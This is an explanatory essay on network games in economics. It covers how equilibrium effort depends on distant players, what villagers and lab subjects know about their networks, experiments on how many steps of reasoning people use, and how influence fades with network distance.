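# Local information and bounded foresight in network games

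## What is a network game, and what are its players usually assumed to know?

A network game is a model in which each player, such as a person or a firm, has a payoff that depends only on its own action and the actions of the players it is linked to. The payoff is a number measuring how well things turn out for that player. Economists use these games to study school effort, crime, job search, the spread of new products and research alliances between firms. Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, survey much of this work and point out that players who have no dealings with each other can still be connected by chains of influence that run through their neighbours. Standard theory assumes that players take these chains into account in full, but it is much less clear whether real people do.

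A network, or graph, is a set of players (the nodes) and the links between them. Two players joined by a link are neighbours. A walk is any route along the links, and it may pass the same player more than once. A path is a walk that visits no player twice. The distance between two players is the number of links on the shortest path between them.

### Effort among co-workers

Take an office in which each worker decides how hard to work, and in which effort pays off better when close colleagues are also putting in effort. Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, uses research effort in a group project as the example. Write aᵢ for the effort of worker i. A simple payoff is

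uᵢ = bᵢaᵢ − ½aᵢ² + λaᵢ × (sum of neighbours' efforts)

Here bᵢ is what worker i gains from each unit of effort without any help, the squared term is the disutility of effort, which rises at an increasing rate, and λ measures how much a neighbour's effort adds to the value of worker i's own.

A player's best response is the action that gives the highest payoff, given what the others do. To find it, hold the neighbours' efforts fixed, differentiate the payoff with respect to aᵢ and set the result to zero. That leaves

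aᵢ = bᵢ + λ × (sum of neighbours' actions)

A worker with bᵢ = 1 and λ = 0.25, whose two close colleagues each put in 2 units of effort, does best by putting in 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 units. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per player, in which each action is a best response to the others. In equilibrium, no worker in the office could gain by changing only their own effort.

This game is a special case of the one in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006), which has an extra term through which each player's effort can discourage every other player's, whether or not they are neighbours. Dropping that term and choosing convenient units gives the equation above.

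When λ is positive, more effort by neighbours makes a player want to do more, and economists call the actions strategic complements. When λ is negative, it makes the player want to do less, and the actions are strategic substitutes. For example, a worker has less reason to write a manual if a colleague has already written one. Games with yes-or-no choices can also be of either kind. In Jackson and Zenou's majority game, a player wants to buy a product if more than half of its neighbours buy it (complements). In their "best-shot" game, a player wants to buy a book only if no neighbour owns a copy to lend (substitutes).

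Games like these can have several equilibria. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a star, in which one hub is linked to every other player and those players have no other links. In the best-shot game, the hub can buy while everyone else borrows, or everyone else can buy while the hub borrows. The linear effort game usually has exactly one equilibrium.

### Five players in a line

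The smallest network that shows the problem properly is a line of five players, 1-2-3-4-5, each with a link to the next. The five best responses are

- a₁ = b₁ + λa₂
- a₂ = b₂ + λ(a₁ + a₃)
- a₃ = b₃ + λ(a₂ + a₄)
- a₄ = b₄ + λ(a₃ + a₅)
- a₅ = b₅ + λa₄

Player 1's equilibrium action depends on player 5's action, even though player 5 does not appear in player 1's equation or payoff. All five equations must hold at once in equilibrium, and a₂ depends on a₃, which depends on a₄, which depends on a₅.

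With bᵢ = 1 for everyone and λ = 0.25, the solution is 1.46, 1.85, 1.92, 1.85, 1.46. Players 2 and 3 have the same bᵢ and the same number of neighbours, but player 3 works harder because both of its neighbours have two neighbours, while one of player 2's neighbours, player 1, has only one. With substitutes (λ = −0.25), the solution is 0.85, 0.62, 0.69, 0.62, 0.85, and the players at the ends work hardest because they have only one neighbour whose work can replace their own.

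For a network of any shape, collect the actions in a list a and the standalone terms in a list b, and let G be the table with a 1 wherever two players are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. All the best responses together are then a = b + λGa. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − λG)a = b, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Hence

a = (I − λG)⁻¹ b = b + λGb + λ²G²b + λ³G³b + …

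The sum on the right is the matrix version of the school formula 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …, and it too works only if the terms shrink. Ballester and colleagues prove that, for complements, the formula gives a unique equilibrium when λ times the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1. This eigenvalue grows as the network gets denser. For the five-player line it is √3, so λ has to stay below about 0.58. Above the limit, each round of mutual encouragement is bigger than the last and efforts grow without limit.

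Distant players affect a player's equilibrium action through the powers of G. The entry of Gᵏ in row i and column j is the number of walks of length k from i to j. Each player's equilibrium action is therefore a sum over all walks starting at that player, where a walk of length k ending at j contributes λᵏbⱼ. Golub (2018), in *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses*, interprets each walk as a chain of best responses in which j's action changes, j's neighbour responds, that player's neighbour responds, and so on until i responds.

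On the line, one walk of length 4 joins players 1 and 5. Four walks of length 6, each with one step back, also join them, as do thirteen of length 8 and infinitely many longer ones. A one-unit rise in b₅ therefore raises a₁ by λ⁴ + 4λ⁶ + 13λ⁸ + …. Some walks, such as 1-2-1, return to their starting point, so player 1's own enthusiasm also affects a₁ through player 2. With substitutes, the effect changes sign at every link, so when player 5 does more, player 4 does less, player 3 more, player 2 less and player 1 more.

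### What the players have to know

The usual justification for this solution is that players have full information, meaning that every player knows the whole graph and all the payoffs, and knows that the others know them too. In *Games under Network Uncertainty*, Chaudhuri, Sarangi and Tzavellas (2023) describe common knowledge of the network as a typical assumption in the field, but add that people in networks rarely have such knowledge. Galeotti and colleagues give the example of a researcher choosing software, who may have a good idea of how many co-authors to expect over the coming years but no idea who they will be.

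The term "full information" tends to cover three assumptions that are better treated separately: players know the graph, they know what others do, and they foresee how others will react.

If all five players on the line must choose once, at the same time, and with no history to go on, player 1 has to work out a₂. To do this, player 1 needs to know the whole graph, λ and all five values of b, and to be confident that the other four players are making the same calculation.

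If player 1 can instead see player 2's effort, player 1 needs only the first of the five equations and can ignore the rest of the graph. Golub (2026) shows that if players repeatedly best-respond to last period's efforts, they reach the same equilibrium, under the same kind of limit on λ.

Players may not even need to see their neighbours' actions. *Learning and selfconfirming equilibria in network games* (Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin, 2023) studies people who observe only their own payoff, such as users of a social media site who cannot tell who is reading them. In the linear game, a player who knows its own bᵢ can subtract what its effort would have earned alone, divide by that effort, and recover the combined influence of its neighbours. The paper calls a belief about this total "shallow" and a belief about the graph and other people's actions "deep". In its steady states, an active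 player has correct shallow beliefs even if its deep beliefs are wrong. A player who chooses zero effort, however, gets a payoff of zero whatever the neighbours do, so it learns nothing and can stay inactive forever because of a false belief. The calculation also fails if strangers' actions affect the payoff directly, because the player cannot work out two unknowns from one payoff.

Nash equilibrium does not assume foresight, although this is the assumption people most often attribute to it by mistake. Each player takes the others' actions as given and considers only whether a different action would do better against them, not how the others would respond to a change. Foresight would change player 1's choice. Suppose player 1 commits to an effort level first, knowing that the other four will then settle into equilibrium around it. With bᵢ = 1 and λ = 0.25, each extra unit of effort from player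 1 raises player 2's effort by about 0.27 units, which benefits player 1. Player 1's best choice therefore rises from 1.46 to about 1.57.

The objection that real people don't look ahead can refer to either their foresight horizon or their depth of reasoning. The foresight horizon is the number of future moves a player takes into account. The depth of reasoning is the number of steps of "what does she think that he will do" that a player works through before choosing. The simultaneous game with no history requires great depth of reasoning but doesn't require players to consider future moves.

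John Nash gave two interpretations of the Nash equilibrium in his unpublished thesis, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. In the first, rational players who know the full structure of the game play it once. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". In the second, which he called "mass action", large populations play the game repeatedly and people learn from experience which actions give higher payoffs. Nash wrote that under this interpretation it is "unnecessary to assume" that players have full knowledge of the game or use complex reasoning.

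That second interpretation answers much of the objection to assuming full information, but it doesn't fully answer it for networks, because Nash's players meet random members of large populations, whereas an office worker meets the same few colleagues every day. Experience also doesn't always lead to equilibrium. The economist Jörgen Weibull, speaking at the same seminar, notes that if people only imitate actions already in use, a population can stay stuck on a poor one because nobody tries anything else.

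### The case for local players

The argument against the standard picture is roughly that nobody in a network of thousands can see much beyond their own contacts. Even someone with a complete map of the network would also need to know everybody's payoffs and trust everybody else to reason correctly from the same map. There is also no obvious reason to attempt this, since payoffs depend only on neighbours. On this view, a theory in which player 1's effort responds to player 5's circumstances assumes a calculation that no real person makes, and economists should expect people to react to their neighbours and ignore everyone else.

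Canen, Schwartz and Song (2017), in *Estimating Local Interactions Among Many Agents Who Observe Their Neighbors*, study a game in which players share private information along links. Equilibrium requires every player to have correct beliefs about the entire network of who observes whom. Canen and colleagues call this "highly unrealistic" and instead model players who use a simple rule of thumb about what others will do. These players still know who their neighbours are and who affects their neighbours' payoffs. Canen and colleagues also show that, in a simple version of the game, these players' choices approach the equilibrium as information widens and reasoning deepens, so the two approaches differ partly in degree.

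Bilò, Gualà and colleagues (2016) argue in *Locality-based Network Creation Games* that complete knowledge of the network is plausible when the network is small but implausible when it is large. They add that having complete knowledge would make matters worse, because finding a best response in the full network is computationally infeasible. This is a strong argument for the games they study, in which players choose which links to build, but it doesn't apply to the effort game, where calculating the best response to neighbours' actions takes one multiplication and one addition.

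The case for local players has a weak step near the end, because player 5 can affect player 1's effort even if player 1 never thinks about player 5. If player 5 slows down, player 4 sees it and slows down a little, then player 3 does, then player 2. Eventually player 1 responds to a change four links away while watching only player 2. The conclusion that distant events have no effect also requires that players choose before the change reaches them, that something breaks the chain, or that the effect fades out on the way.

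It also matters why player 1 fails to react. One possible reason is that player 1 doesn't know about player 5 because its observation radius (the distance up to which it can see links, signals or actions) is too short. Telling player 1 the news could then change its choice. Another is that player 1 has the whole map and the news but doesn't reason four steps along the line, in which case more news won't help. Both ignorance and short reasoning count against the full-information account as a description of how people choose.

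The remaining possibility is that the effect is too small to bother with. That would be consistent with the standard theory, because a perfectly informed and rational player would hardly change its effort either. At λ = 0.25, a one-unit rise in b₅ raises player 1's equilibrium effort by only 1/195, or about 0.005, so an experimenter who sees no response learns almost nothing about what player 1 knows or how far it reasons. At λ = 0.5, the same rise adds a third of a unit, and a lack of response would need explaining.

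## How much do people know about their network, and how many steps do they reason across it?

Economists have mostly studied people's ignorance of distant events in a network separately from their tendency to reason only a few steps across it. They have examined what people in villages and workplaces know about their networks, and they have run laboratory experiments in which participants see the whole network, to isolate how they reason.

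### What villagers know about each other's links

The most direct evidence on what people know about their network comes from 75 villages in Karnataka, in southern India, where researchers already had a nearly complete map of the network. In 2012 they had surveyed 89% of the roughly 16,500 households about twelve kinds of relationship, such as who visits whom, who lends money to whom and who prays together. They counted a link if either household reported it, so the map covered almost 99% of pairs of households.

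In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees?*, Breza, Chandrasekhar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2018) describe a survey from 2015, when the researchers returned and asked 4,554 villagers about other people's links. Each respondent was asked about five pairs of fellow villagers, chosen so that one pair was about one link away from the respondent, one about two links away, and so on up to five or more. For each pair, the respondent said whether the two socialised, whether they borrowed money from each other and whether they gave each other advice before important decisions. Respondents could also answer "Don't know".

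Villagers answered "don't know" 46% of the time. About 20% of all answers were correct, which works out at 37% of the guesses that people were willing to make. (One sentence in the paper gives 20% as the success rate of the guesses themselves. The tables rule this out: there were 66,810 answers, 35,909 of them guesses, and roughly 13,300 were right.)

A success rate of 37% on yes-or-no questions is worse than tossing a coin, and someone who always said "no" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The villagers tended to see links where there were none. They answered correctly on 57% of the questions about linked pairs but only 7% of those about unlinked pairs. (Weighted by the number of questions, these figures average to 24%, not 20%, so something in the table is slightly off, but the gap between them is too wide for that to matter.) Breza and colleagues calculate that the network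 the villagers perceive is at least 38% denser than the mapped one.

Some of the answers scored as wrong may have been right. The questions came three years after the network was mapped, so respondents may have known about friendships and loans that began in between. They may also have used a looser definition of socialising than the surveyors did. These differences are unlikely to explain most of the errors, but they probably explain some of the excess "yes" answers.

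Knowledge also fell quickly with distance in the network. For pairs who were linked, each extra step between the respondent and the pair (averaging the distances to the two people) raised the chance of a "don't know" by 12.2 percentage points. This estimate is based on comparing answers from the same respondent and controls for caste, housing and geography. Other estimates, including those for unlinked pairs, range from 8 to 15 points. The chance of a correct answer about a linked pair fell by about 9 points per step.

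Among people who did guess, though, accuracy fell by only one or two points per step of distance for linked pairs, and didn't detectably change for unlinked ones. So distance mainly affects whether people have an opinion at all. This is because in 36% of cases the respondent did not know one or both of the people, which accounts for about three-quarters of the "don't knows". When respondents knew both people, they almost always offered an opinion, and it was often wrong.

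These villages are small, with an average of 196 households, and the average respondent has links to about 20 others. If people there cannot say who is linked to whom two or three steps away, people in a city or a large company probably can't either. Academics seem to do no better. Breza and colleagues cite a 1983 study by the sociologist Noah Friedkin, who found that professors at Chicago and Columbia were less likely to know what a colleague was working on if that colleague was further away in the network.

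This evidence counts heavily against full information as a literal description of what people know, but less heavily against the predictions that economists derive from it. A player who can see its neighbours' efforts doesn't need to know the graph, and the survey didn't cover whether villagers know how hard their neighbours work or how much they lend. It also didn't collect probabilities. A villager who thinks a link is 40% likely and one who has no idea might both say "don't know", yet the first could still make a sensible decision based on a rough expectation. Breza and colleagues work out how much effort such half-informed players would choose, but they assume that players know the odds of every link, which is generous given how badly villagers misjudge the density of their own network.

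Showing people the whole network once would not fully solve the problem, because they also misremember what they have seen. In *Network cognition*, Dessì, Gallo and Goyal gave laboratory subjects a position in a network, showed them a picture of it, then took the picture away and asked questions about the network. Subjects underestimated the average number of links per person. They also overestimated how many people had an unusual number of links and underestimated how many had a common number. The same three biases appeared in survey data from a Silicon Valley firm and a university research centre. People's accuracy depended on their position in the network and on its shape, and their errors affected their economic decisions.

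The laboratory subjects thought the network was sparser than it was, while the Indian villagers thought it was denser. This may just be because the subjects estimated a total, while the villagers were asked about two named people, a question to which it is easy to answer "yes, probably". Either way, it would be unwise to assume that people's beliefs about their network are wrong in one known direction.

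### Naming well-connected people without a map

Villagers do far better when asked who would be good at spreading news. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) tested these answers in two large field experiments.

The first took place in 213 villages in Karnataka. In each village, the team told three or five households about a promotion in which anyone who called a toll-free number would win cash or a mobile phone. The team picked these households at random in a third of the villages, village elders in another third, and people whom other villagers had named as good spreaders of information in the rest. The random households produced 8.1 calls per village on average, the elders 6.9 and the nominees 11.7.

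In the second experiment, the team recruited six people in each of 521 villages in the state of Haryana to remind others about monthly vaccination camps for a year. In villages where the six were randomly chosen heads of household, an average of about 18 children got at least one shot at each camp. Where villagers had nominated the six for spreading information, the average was 23. Where villagers had nominated them for being trustworthy, the average fell in between and was not clearly distinguishable statistically from either of the other two.

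Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the network's links can still learn who is well connected by counting how often they hear each person's name. In their model, news starts with different people at different times and passes along each link with some probability, together with the name of the person it started with. A listener who tallies these names, without knowing what route any of the news took, will eventually rank everyone correctly by "diffusion centrality", a measure of how widely news from a person travels.

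Diffusion centrality, like equilibrium effort in the linear game, is a sum over walks. The two measures rank people in the same order if all players have the same standalone term, λ equals the chance that news crosses a link, and news travels for long enough. A villager who could not draw the network might therefore have a good idea of who would work hardest in the full-information equilibrium.

Some evidence supports the counting story. In 33 villages for which the researchers had maps, nominees had high diffusion centrality even after allowing for their number of friends, their leadership roles and where they lived. Villagers also tended to name people whose news should have reached them personally more often, as one would expect if they had been counting for only a limited time. But when the researchers compared nominees with other people who had received the news, allowing for diffusion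 centrality barely reduced the nominees' advantage, so villagers may also be picking people who are talkative, charismatic or widely listened to.

A ranking of who is well connected also contains much less information than a map of the network. Player 1 can know that player 5 is well connected without knowing that player 5 has just stopped working, or which of player 1's neighbours this will affect first. The gossip experiments show that people can learn something about distant parts of their network without seeing them, but they learn an average that forms slowly and would not help them detect a sudden change.

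### Reasoning around a ring

In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) used ring games to measure how far people reason across a network they can see in full.

In a simplified version, four players each choose red or blue. Player 1 earns $10 for matching player 2, player 2 for matching player 3, and player 3 for matching player 4. Player 4's payoff depends on player 1's choice, which closes the ring, but red pays player 4 more than blue whatever player 1 does. In a second game, the first three players' payoffs are the same, but blue always pays player 4 more.

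What should change between the two games?

- Player 4 should switch from red to blue. This takes no thought about anybody else.
- Player 3's own payoffs have not changed, so player 3 has a reason to switch only if he expects player 4 to respond to hers.
- Player 2 has a reason to switch only if she expects player 3 to expect player 4 to respond.
- Player 1 needs one more step: he must expect player 2 to have thought all this through.

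If we count links from each player to the player whose action affects their payoff, player 4 is one link from player 3, two from player 2 and three from player 1. A change in the payoffs of someone k links away should therefore affect the choices of only those players who reason k steps beyond their own payoffs. An experimenter can infer how far a person reasons by putting that person in all four positions.

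| Steps beyond own payoffs | As player 4 | As player 3 | As player 2 | As player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | switches | same choice | same choice | same choice |
| 1 | switches | switches | same choice | same choice |
| 2 | switches | switches | switches | same choice |
| 3 or more | switches | switches | switches | switches |

The games in Kneeland's experiment had three actions per player and irregular payoffs, so that nobody could spot the answer at a glance. Each of her 116 subjects made eight decisions, one for each position in each game, and had to spend at least 90 seconds per decision.

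She classed 93% of them as rational, meaning that they responded correctly to their own payoffs. Of the whole group, 71% were rational and believed that others were too, 44% went one order further, and 22% went at least one order beyond that. So about seven in ten people reacted to a change one link away, fewer than half to a change two links away, and about a fifth to a change three links away.

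*Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (Kneeland, 2015) lists all the subjects' choices. Of the 116 subjects, 79 fit one of the four patterns exactly, which someone choosing at random would do about 0.6% of the time.

Her method assumes that people who don't reason as far as player 4 make the same choice in both games. This is reasonable, since nothing they are thinking about has changed, but people don't always choose consistently. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) report in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that when Lim and Xiong had subjects play Kneeland's games several times, up to 77% gave different answers to the same problem at least once. Inconsistency alone would rarely lead someone to the right answer in both games, so it probably doesn't overturn the main result, but it does make neighbouring groups harder to tell apart.

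The design also prevented subjects from learning through experience. They faced new partners in each game and saw no results until the end. Kneeland had to do this to measure reasoning, but it means we cannot infer from ring games whether people in long-standing networks need to reason this way at all. A worker who has spent ten years in the same office may react well to trouble three desks away because she has seen what usually follows, without thinking about what her colleagues expect each other to do. We cannot learn this from the village survey either, since nobody asked the villagers about their habits.

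Finally, the subjects could see every payoff table. Outside the laboratory, a person would have to learn player 4's new payoffs before reasoning about them, and the Karnataka evidence suggests that many people three links away would not even know player 4's name.

### How stable is the measured depth?

Other researchers soon reran the ring games with changes, and the results moved around a good deal.

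Jin (2016), in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, noticed that in one of Kneeland's two games the correct choices for players 1, 2 and 3 were also the rows with the largest total payoff, so a subject could get them right by adding up the payoffs in each row. Consistent with this, 82.5% of subjects in Kneeland's main sessions chose correctly as player 1 in that game, compared with 41.3% in the other.

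Jin designed two new pairs of games and ran them with 192 Berkeley undergraduates. In the first pair, the correct row never had the largest total. Over 40% of subjects still reasoned at least two steps beyond their own payoffs, much as in Kneeland's results, so adding up rows does not seem to have inflated her figures much. In the second pair, where one game's correct rows had the smallest totals and contained a zero, the share of deep reasoners dropped to 10%.

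In that game, 99% of subjects chose the action that was always better for them as player 4, so player 3 could be nearly certain what player 4 would do. Yet only 45% of subjects chose the correct row as player 3, because it paid nothing if player 4 made a mistake. Jin identifies 17 subjects who seem to have worked out the answer but avoided it whenever it carried a risk of zero, so their caution looks like shallow reasoning in the data. Over a third of the subjects who played these games fitted none of the four patterns. Jin also gave people at most 60 seconds per decision, where Kneeland had required at least 90, and this probably added some simple mistakes.

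So a person's measured depth of reasoning depends partly on how much they stand to lose if someone along the chain doesn't act as expected. The same applies in networks. A firm might reorganise production in response to news about its supplier's supplier only if it would lose little by being wrong.

Cerigioni and colleagues worry instead that ring games may teach people to reason in steps, because each payoff table leads to the next. To test this, they invented a variant, the e-ring game, in which two players each receive one or two messages. A player's payoffs depend on how many messages that player received, and players are often unsure how many the other one got. Players still have to work through four payoff tables in order, but the order is no longer obvious.

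They gave both kinds of game, along with three standard ones, to 229 engineering students in Madrid. Of these students, 48 had shown no sign of reasoning about others in at least two of the three standard games. Yet 21% of this group placed in the top category in the ring games, compared with 8% in the e-ring games. Students who had played the ring games first also scored about 10% higher on the e-ring games, perhaps because they had learned how to solve them. Real networks don't come with tables that point to each other, so Kneeland's 22% is probably too high an estimate of how many people would reason three links out unprompted.

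Depth of reasoning may not be a trait that people carry from one situation to another. Chen, Fong and Lin (2024), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, point out that Cerigioni and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in number-guessing games. Chen and colleagues suspected that beliefs about opponents caused the low correlation, since someone who can reason four steps has no use for the fourth if they think everyone else stops at one.

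They solved this by having people play against computers and truthfully telling them that the computers were fully rational. For comparison, subjects also played against recorded human choices. People reasoned more deeply against the computers and were more consistent, with about 38% showing the same level of reasoning in ring games and guessing games. Chen and colleagues call this remarkably stable, which seems too strong, since it is only 6 percentage points more than one would expect if levels in the two games were unrelated. Against human choices, people were no more consistent than expected by chance.

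### Limited ability or low expectations of others

The robot experiment suggests that many people can reason further than they usually do. In a network, people may stop early because they can't follow a long chain, and then better information about distant players won't help them. But they may also stop because they don't trust the people in the middle to follow it, in which case their behaviour could change as soon as they have reason to.

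Jin uses a three-player ring to separate mistrust of other players from a limited ability to reason. Player 3 has a colour that always pays more, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 1 wants to match player 2. When everyone chooses at once, player 1 has to trust that player 2 trusts player 3. In a second version, player 2 chooses after seeing player 3's choice, and everyone knows this. Player 1 still has to work backwards through all three players, but only needs to trust that player 3 will take the better colour and that player 2 will respond to that choice. A player 1 who went wrong in the first version out of mistrust should now choose correctly. One who can't manage the third step of reasoning should still get it wrong.

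Jin used four-player versions of these games to classify whether people were limited by their expectations of others or by their own ability. These people normally used two or three steps in total, counting the response to their own payoffs as the first. Of the 50 who used two steps, Jin classed 21 as limited by expectations and 21 by ability, with 8 unclear. Of the 39 who used three, 20 were limited by expectations and 15 by ability, with 4 unclear. Scores on a short test of whether people stop to check their first intuition fitted this division, at least among the two-step reasoners, where those classed as limited by ability scored much lower.

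The argument assumes that thinking "player 2 will respond to what he sees" is as hard as thinking "player 2 will work out what player 3 is going to do". The first seems easier. If it is, some of the people Jin counts as mistrustful may struggle with the harder reasoning, and the true share limited by ability would be more than half.

*Bounded Reasoning* (Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland, 2016), however, suggests that the usual measure understates how far some people reason. It reanalyses Kneeland's original data to find subjects who responded to changes in others' payoffs without giving the textbook answer. Someone who thinks player 4 chooses blindly has no reason to respond when player 4's payoffs change, and someone who is certain that player 4 is rational will give the textbook answer. A third person might think player 4 is probably rational but possibly follows a rule of thumb, such as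 choosing the row with the biggest number. This person will respond to the change, and may well give a non-textbook answer. Of the subjects who appeared on the usual measure to reason at most one step beyond their own payoffs, 47% were thinking further along the chain than that measure suggested.

Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, then tested this idea in a new experiment and found such a gap in at least 60% of subjects. To check that these subjects weren't simply making mistakes, they gave a second group games that differed only in the payoffs of the player with an always-better action, and the same action remained better. The two sets of games are equivalent for perfectly rational players, and careless clicking should look the same in both, but subjects behaved differently in them.

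The choices of 88% of subjects fit a simple account in which people expect others to be rational with some probability, and otherwise to pick the row with the best maximum, minimum or total. Friedenberg and Kneeland use a looser criterion than Jin, since they count anyone who thinks about others' methods as reasoning about them, even if that person couldn't work out the full solution. This may be why they find fewer people at the limit of their ability.

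The subjects with a gap also earned more on average than those without one, so their doubts about other people seem to have helped them. Kneeland's data show why doubt would help, since only 47.5% of subjects in her main sessions made the textbook choice as player 2 in the harder of her two games. A player 1 who reasoned correctly along the chain to player 4, and expected player 2 to have done the same, would have been wrong about player 2 more often than not.

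## When does a distant player's choice matter too little to react to?

Kneeland designed her ring games so that a change in one player's payoffs reached every other player at full strength, and anyone who ignored it could lose money. In most network games, influence weakens with distance. If it weakens quickly enough, players will almost completely ignore distant players, even when everyone knows the whole graph and every payoff and can follow a chain of reasoning of any length. How quickly it weakens depends mainly on how strongly neighbours affect each other and on how the number of players grows with distance.

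### How influence fades along a line

Take the five-player line again and raise b₅ by 1. Write xᵢ for the change in player i's equilibrium action. Nothing has happened to the standalone terms of players 1 to 4, so

- x₁ = λx₂
- x₂ = λ(x₁ + x₃)
- x₃ = λ(x₂ + x₄)
- x₄ = λ(x₃ + x₅)
- x₅ = 1 + λx₄

The easiest way to solve these equations is to start at player 1's end and write the other variables as multiples of x₁. With λ = 0.25, the first equation gives x₂ = 4x₁. The second gives x₃ = 4x₂ − x₁ = 15x₁, the third x₄ = 4x₃ − x₂ = 56x₁, and the fourth x₅ = 4x₄ − x₃ = 209x₁. The last equation then becomes 209x₁ = 1 + 14x₁, so x₁ = 1/195, or about 0.005. With λ = 0.45, the multiples for x₂ through x₅ are 2.22, 3.94, 6.53 and 10.57. The last equation becomes 10.57x₁ = 1 + 2.94x₁, so x₁ is about 0.13.

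| Change in equilibrium action | Player 5 | Player 4 | Player 3 | Player 2 | Player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 1.072 | 0.287 | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| λ = 0.45 | 1.385 | 0.855 | 0.516 | 0.291 | 0.131 |

When λ rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the effect on player 1 grows more than 25-fold. The contribution of the direct walk from player 5 to player 1, λ⁴, grows only about tenfold. The rest of the increase comes from walks that double back. When player 4 works harder, player 5 responds by working harder too, which encourages player 4 again, and the same feedback occurs between every pair of neighbours. Each extra pair of steps multiplies a walk's contribution by λ² but roughly triples the number of walks (1, 4, 13, 40 and so on). The total contribution of walks of each length is therefore about 3λ² times that of walks two steps shorter. This factor is 0.19 at λ = 0.25 and 0.61 at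 λ = 0.45, so the direct walk's share of the total effect falls from 76% to 31%. At the upper limit of λ, the critical value of 0.58, 3λ² reaches 1 and the contributions stop shrinking as walks get longer.

With substitutes the signs alternate, but the sizes are the same.

On a very long line, each link multiplies the effect by a constant q, which solves q = λ(1 + q²). q is about 0.27 when λ = 0.25 and about 0.63 when λ = 0.45. Ten links therefore reduce the effect by a factor of about 500,000 when λ = 0.25, but only about 100 when λ = 0.45. At λ = 0.5, the critical value for a very long line, q is 1 and the effect doesn't fade.

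Some fading of this kind occurs in every network below its critical value. Benzi and Rinelli (2021), in *Refined decay bounds on the entries of spectral projectors*, set out a known bound on the inverse of a sparse matrix (one with mostly zero entries). Applied to I − λG, it implies that a change in bⱼ changes aᵢ by at most a constant times q to the power of the distance between i and j, where

q = (√r − 1)/(√r + 1)

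and r is the largest eigenvalue of I − λG divided by the smallest. For a long line this gives the same 0.27 and 0.63. As λ approaches the critical value, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero, r grows without limit and q approaches 1. The number of players matters only through the eigenvalues, so a line of a million players is no worse than a line of a thousand. Benzi and Rinelli add that the bound can be far too pessimistic for some matrices.

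A player also loses less by ignoring a distant change than these effects might suggest. In the effort game, a player whose action differs from the best response by e loses only ½e², because payoffs are flat near the best response. If everyone else has adjusted to the rise in b₅ and player 1 hasn't, player 1 loses about 0.00001 at λ = 0.25 and about 0.009 at λ = 0.45, where the payoff is more than 5. If finding out about player 5 would reduce player 1's payoff by any appreciable amount, it would be sensible not to find out.

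This fading doesn't depend on people being selfish or badly informed. *Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Graph-Structured Nonlinear Programs* (2021) covers problems in which a single optimiser chooses the values at every node of a graph. Under standard regularity conditions, the best choice at one node responds exponentially less to changes at nodes further away. The same kind of fading would occur if a manager set all five workers' efforts.

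### Solving only the nearby part of the game

A player who knows that influence fades could skip most of the calculation by solving the game only on the nearby part of the network. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2026) proves a limit on the resulting error.

They need a contraction condition, which requires that a change in neighbours' actions always causes a smaller change in a player's best response. Let ρ be the most a player's best response can change when none of its neighbours changes its action by more than one unit. The condition is that ρ is below 1. Payoffs don't have to be quadratic. In general, ρ is the rate at which neighbours' actions shift the marginal payoff of a player's own action, divided by the rate at which that marginal payoff falls as the player increases that action. In the effort game, ρ is λ times the largest number of neighbours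 any player has. On the line, it is 2λ, which is 0.5 at λ = 0.25 and 0.9 at λ = 0.45.

Neuman and Tuschmann compare a player's equilibrium action in the full game with its equilibrium action in a smaller game, which keeps only the players within k links of that player and treats everyone further away as choosing zero. They show that the two actions differ by at most 2ρᵏM, where M is the largest size that any player's action can have.

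The proof uses repeated best responses. In both games, every action starts at zero, and all players best-respond to the zeros, then to the resulting actions, and so on. These rounds are only steps in the calculation. In the first round, the central player's action depends only on its own payoff. In the second, it also depends on its neighbours' payoffs, and by round k it depends on the payoffs of players up to k − 1 links away. Payoffs outside the ball don't affect the central player's action in round k, so that action is the same in both games.

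Each round also multiplies the largest remaining distance from equilibrium by ρ or less. That distance was at most M at the start, so after k rounds the central player's action is within ρᵏM of each of its equilibrium values, the one in the full game and the one in the small game. These two values therefore differ by at most 2ρᵏM.

If M = 1, errors are fractions of the largest possible action. For an error of at most 0.01, 2ρᵏ must be no more than 0.01, so the radius k must be at least log(0.005)/log(ρ). This is 7.6 at ρ = 0.5, so 8 links are enough. At ρ = 0.9 it is 50.3, so 51 links are needed.

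A radius of 51 is hardly local, but the bound has to cover every network with the same ρ, and some need a much smaller radius. On a very long line with bᵢ = 1 for everyone, a radius of 4 is enough to get within 1% of the equilibrium action at λ = 0.25, and 11 is enough at λ = 0.45. The bound is much tighter for a branching tree in which everyone has many neighbours, because the number of players left out grows quickly with distance.

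Neuman and Tuschmann also consider what happens if every player solves the game only on its own ball. If payoffs don't change too steeply with actions, no player could then gain more than a fixed multiple of ρᵏM by switching actions. So players who each know only part of the network can come close to a Nash equilibrium of the full game, as long as they solve their local games correctly and the balls are big enough. But a player with a radius of 8 has to know the links and payoffs of everyone within 8 links, whereas many villagers in Karnataka could not say who was linked to whom at a distance of two or three.

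The same argument implies that distant players' actions are almost unrelated if all players' circumstances are independent. After enough rounds to get close to equilibrium, each player's action still depends only on the circumstances of players within a certain distance. If two players are so far apart that nobody is within that distance of both, their actions at that point are independent. Neuman and Tuschmann's bound on the covariance between two players' actions falls by a factor of ρ for every two links between them.

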